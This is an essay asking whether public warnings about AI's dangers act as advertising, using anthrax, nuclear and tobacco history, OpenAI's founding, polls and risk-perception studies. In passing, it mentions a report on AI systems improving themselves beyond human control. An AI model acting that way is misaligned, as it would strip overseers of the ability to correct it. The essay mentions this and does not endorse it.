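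An advertisement has to draw attention to something and raise demand for it by making it look worth having. A newspaper report of food poisoning at a restaurant draws attention to the restaurant but drives customers away. With AI, the demand could come from customers, investors, governments, or people who decide to build the technology themselves.

### Drawing attention to a danger

Public warnings draw attention by design. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) studies the risks of spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One of these is the *attention hazard*, in which pointing to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is "already 'known'". For example, a headline about a poison recipe on page 212 of an old chemistry book would help a poisoner, although anyone could have looked it up. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a warning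 can be hazardous in his sense without being inflated.

Warnings may have prompted al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote to the head of its military committee that the group had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying they were worried about how easy it was to make them from common materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In 1997 Cohen had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

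George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1998, Osama bin Laden also called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. So the warnings probably steered people who already wanted such a weapon towards a particular kind.

Al-Qaeda's programme failed. Its first microbiologist never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The claim that such weapons are simple to make was exaggerated, since even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of experts, ran into serious trouble. Zawahiri was also an unusual audience, because he wanted to kill a great many people and so saw the harm described as a benefit. Most people who hear that AI could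 kill everyone don't want that to happen.

Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, by contrast, set out to recruit. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, largely written by Szilard, which warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked for contact between the government and the physicists, and for help finding money. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000 for experiments. The vast wartime programme began only in 1942, after a British report had found that a bomb was feasible, so the letter was one cause among several. It gave Roosevelt a reason to want the bomb himself, because Hitler might get one first.

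### How fear of AI recruited people to build it

Fear of AI was also one reason OpenAI was founded. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. By December the two had helped found OpenAI.

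In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about someone who wanted him to stop, but he is a good source on his own decision. The people Yudkowsky interested in AGI didn't have to believe that the AI of 2015 was any good, because they were worried about a future system and wanted to be the ones who built it.

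Alexander retells a New Yorker story about what happened next. In 2017 Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and feared an arms race, hired an adviser named Page Hedley. Hedley showed OpenAI's executives how they might prevent one by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.

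A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* concluded in 2023 that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race". But the commenter also said that ChatGPT gave people a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI. A machine that can do paid work would have attracted investors even if nobody had worried about extinction. The people who did worry probably changed who built it, and perhaps how soon.

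Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up by insisting that AGI was close. He says this gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and encouraged the White House to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He also thinks it may partly explain why the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive when Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable systems in war and kill people by accident.

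Praise from somebody with nothing to sell is often more convincing than praise from the seller, so independent warners may give AI companies their best publicity. But Marcus offers the link to Hegseth only as a possibility. An official who had seen a model summarise a thousand intelligence reports wouldn't need warnings about AI to see that it was useful.

Marcus mainly blames the warners for overselling how soon AGI would arrive. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away. He must therefore think that people can warn about AI without hurting their own cause, at least if they are realistic about present systems.

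### Whether the warnings brought in money

A 2023 editorial in Nature claimed that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development of AI then made more people worry.

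ChatGPT isn't a completely separate explanation, because fear of AI was part of why a few founders started OpenAI in 2015. But investors in 2023 could try the product themselves.

Some warnings look like sales pitches. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) reports that Altman warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the electricity grid while he was pitching OpenAI's products to them. A locksmith advertises in the same way when he tells you about burglaries in your street. The burglaries may be real, and you may need a better lock, but he is still advertising. Someone with no locks to sell who gives the same warning is not advertising.

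A warning can attract one audience and repel another. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger says that Altman's predictions of vast job losses signalled to investors that they must not miss out. He also blames those predictions for much of the public backlash against data centres.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks that the companies lose more than they gain from the warnings. He wrote in September 2026 that politicians had responded to the latest warnings from Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, just as the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. Kantrowitz accepts that a technology that might kill us all could sound too powerful not to buy. But if the warnings are marketing, he writes, they are "a massive failure". He thinks the warnings are better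 marketing for the whistleblowers, who can get book deals and podcast appearances.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the political response to Jacob Coxon's resignation. In one poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz doubts that the shift in opinion is quite as large as it looks.

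These polls show that more people wanted restrictions, which doesn't mean fewer wanted chatbots. A manager can vote for a candidate who promises to slow AI down and renew the office's chatbot subscription the following week. Even so, new restrictions could cost the companies far more than a few extra subscriptions would bring in.

Restrictions can also suit the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies talk about future catastrophes to make present harms seem small and to suggest that only they can control what they make.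 If he is right, a company could gain from a warning even if it didn't help sell anything. But companies also lobby in other ways, and the order of events doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law.

### What other industries did

Other industries have usually treated talk of danger as bad for business. Kayser-Bril describes a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York where tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. One Percent Rule's *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* quotes a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." Coal and oil companies used the same method against climate science.

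The comparison suggests that frightening people is an odd way to sell things, but it is imperfect because a danger from AI may make people think that AI is clever, while lung cancer doesn't make anyone think that cigarettes taste better. Nuclear power is a closer match, because the same process releases energy in a bomb and in a reactor. According to Kayser-Bril, the nuclear industry also always played down its risks. He concludes that the AI companies have invented a radically new strategy, but another explanation is that some of the people who run them are worried.

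Alexander defends that explanation and says a corporate plot to spread such fears would be "incredibly dumb". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. This is good evidence that marketing departments didn't invent the warnings, but even warnings from people with no ties to AI companies could help market those companies' products.

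### What people think after reading about a risk

Psychologists have found that people who read about a technology's risks tend to rate its benefits lower. They should rate them higher if danger made a technology look worth having.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked just over 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read one of four short texts about each technology, saying only that its risks were high, that its risks were low, that its benefits were high or that its benefits were low, and rated everything again.

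One text described the good safety record of nuclear power and didn't mention its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Finucane and colleagues explain this by the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing by their general good or bad feeling about it instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately.

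The effect had many exceptions. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction in only 331 of 657 cases. In 45 percent of those 331 cases, the other rating moved the opposite way, as when a student who now thought nuclear power riskier also thought it less useful. The other rating stayed the same in 31 percent, and in the remaining 23 percent both ratings rose or both fell.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high risks lowered people's ratings of the benefits by about one point out of ten. The researchers caution that neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause, because people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad".

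Neither experiment was about AI, and the difference could matter. The text on the high risks of nuclear power described radioactive waste and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which suggest that the technology works badly, while a warning that an AI system can break into any bank suggests that it works well. Also, the American participants rated the benefits to society as a whole, whereas an investor may care only about profit. And an advertisement doesn't have to persuade most people. A warning that puts off nine readers still works as an advertisement if it leads the tenth to invest a billion dollars. So the experiments are fair evidence that danger alone doesn't sell a technology, but they leave open whether a warning can sell one by also showing what it can do.

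### How the warning ends and what it names

Whether a warning advertises AI depends a good deal on what the warner asks people to do, which suggests that warners can avoid advertising. Someone who says "This could kill us all, so let us build it safely" is asking for support to build it, and often for money as well. The Einstein–Szilard letter was a warning of this kind. But someone who says "This could kill us all, so do not build it" is asking people to do without it.

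A reader can still turn "do not build it" into a reason to build by adding that somebody will build it anyway, so it should be somebody careful. Altman reasoned this way in his email to Musk. Yudkowsky had made this reasoning easier, because in the 2000s his institute hoped to design a safe superintelligence. He and Nate Soares now say that nobody should build one. Warners can't stop readers from adding this thought, but they can argue against it, for example by proposing a ban that covers every country and explaining how inspectors would enforce it. This removes the reason to race only for readers who think the ban would work. Others may still race, and the warning may have given them the idea.

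How much a warning advertises also depends on what it is about. When Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release, readers learned the name of a product, what it could do and who made it. Superintelligence is not for sale, but someone alarmed by a warning about it can buy shares in the companies that are trying to build it. A warning about a kind of system can therefore promote a whole industry, much as a campaign that tells people to drink milk helps every dairy. This is especially true if the warner says that the industry is about to succeed. The warning does much less for the industry if the warner says that success is far off or would need different methods. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about learning machines probably sold few computers.

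Public warnings about AI almost inevitably draw attention to it, but the people who give them can do a lot to avoid making AI look worth having.

### "Doom trolling"

In June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a report on the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He imagines Ford releasing a glossy paper saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist.

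He argues that if the companies believe their products may cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and do all they can to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He thinks their behavior is indefensible either way, and that they should act like ordinary companies, which explain what their products do and why they are worth the price.

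The comparison with Ford doesn't support the idea that warning of danger attracts customers, because a warning that a truck might catch fire would put buyers off. To explain why Anthropic would gain from such a report, Newport has to add that self-improving AI, unlike a burning truck, sounds impressive. If Ford did expect fires, it would be right to tell people, and the outrage would be that it kept selling the trucks.

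A company could also reply that it believes in the danger, but thinks the world would be worse off if only its less careful rivals were building AI. Newport thinks companies that say this are pretending to be reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. He may be right, and the belief is convenient for a company. But his dilemma is about whether the companies should be building AI at all, and they could escape it by stopping work without withdrawing their warnings. The dilemma doesn't apply to Coxon, who resigned, or to Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023.

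### Whether silence would be better

One of Newport's readers objected that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and worked hard to hide them. Few people would now defend that secrecy. But Zawahiri's message suggests that officials might have done better to say less about anthrax.

Whether to warn depends on whether the warning would help defenders more than attackers. Suppose ten groups are trying to use a dangerous technology and each has a 4 percent chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.4. If a public warning attracts two more groups but leads to precautions that halve everyone's chance, the expected number falls to 0.24 (12 × 0.02). If the precautions reduce each group's chance only to 3.6 percent, it rises to 0.43, and silence would have been better. With two extra groups, the warning does more good than harm only if it reduces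 each group's chance by more than a sixth.

People who warn can often improve these odds by choosing whom to tell and how much to say. In early 1939 Szilard urged other physicists not to publish their results on uranium, and that summer he and Einstein wrote privately to the president. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker before telling the public. Cohen could have asked Congress for vaccines without holding up a bag of sugar on television.

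*Information Hazards*, by Bloom and Alex_Altair, says that excessive controls on information have their own dangers too. People can't vote on a danger they have never heard of, or check whether a company has exaggerated it. Mowshowitz writes that current employees of AI companies face pressure, mostly cultural, not to discuss existential risk, so the public hears about it mainly from people who have left.

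Staying silent about superintelligence would also keep very little from the people who might build it. In 2010 a warning could still give a future founder the idea. By September 2026, as Kantrowitz notes, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to build AI that improves itself. The people who learned most from Coxon's warning were probably outside the industry. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had arranged to see one member of Congress that month, and about six came. They asked him how much time they had and what they should do.
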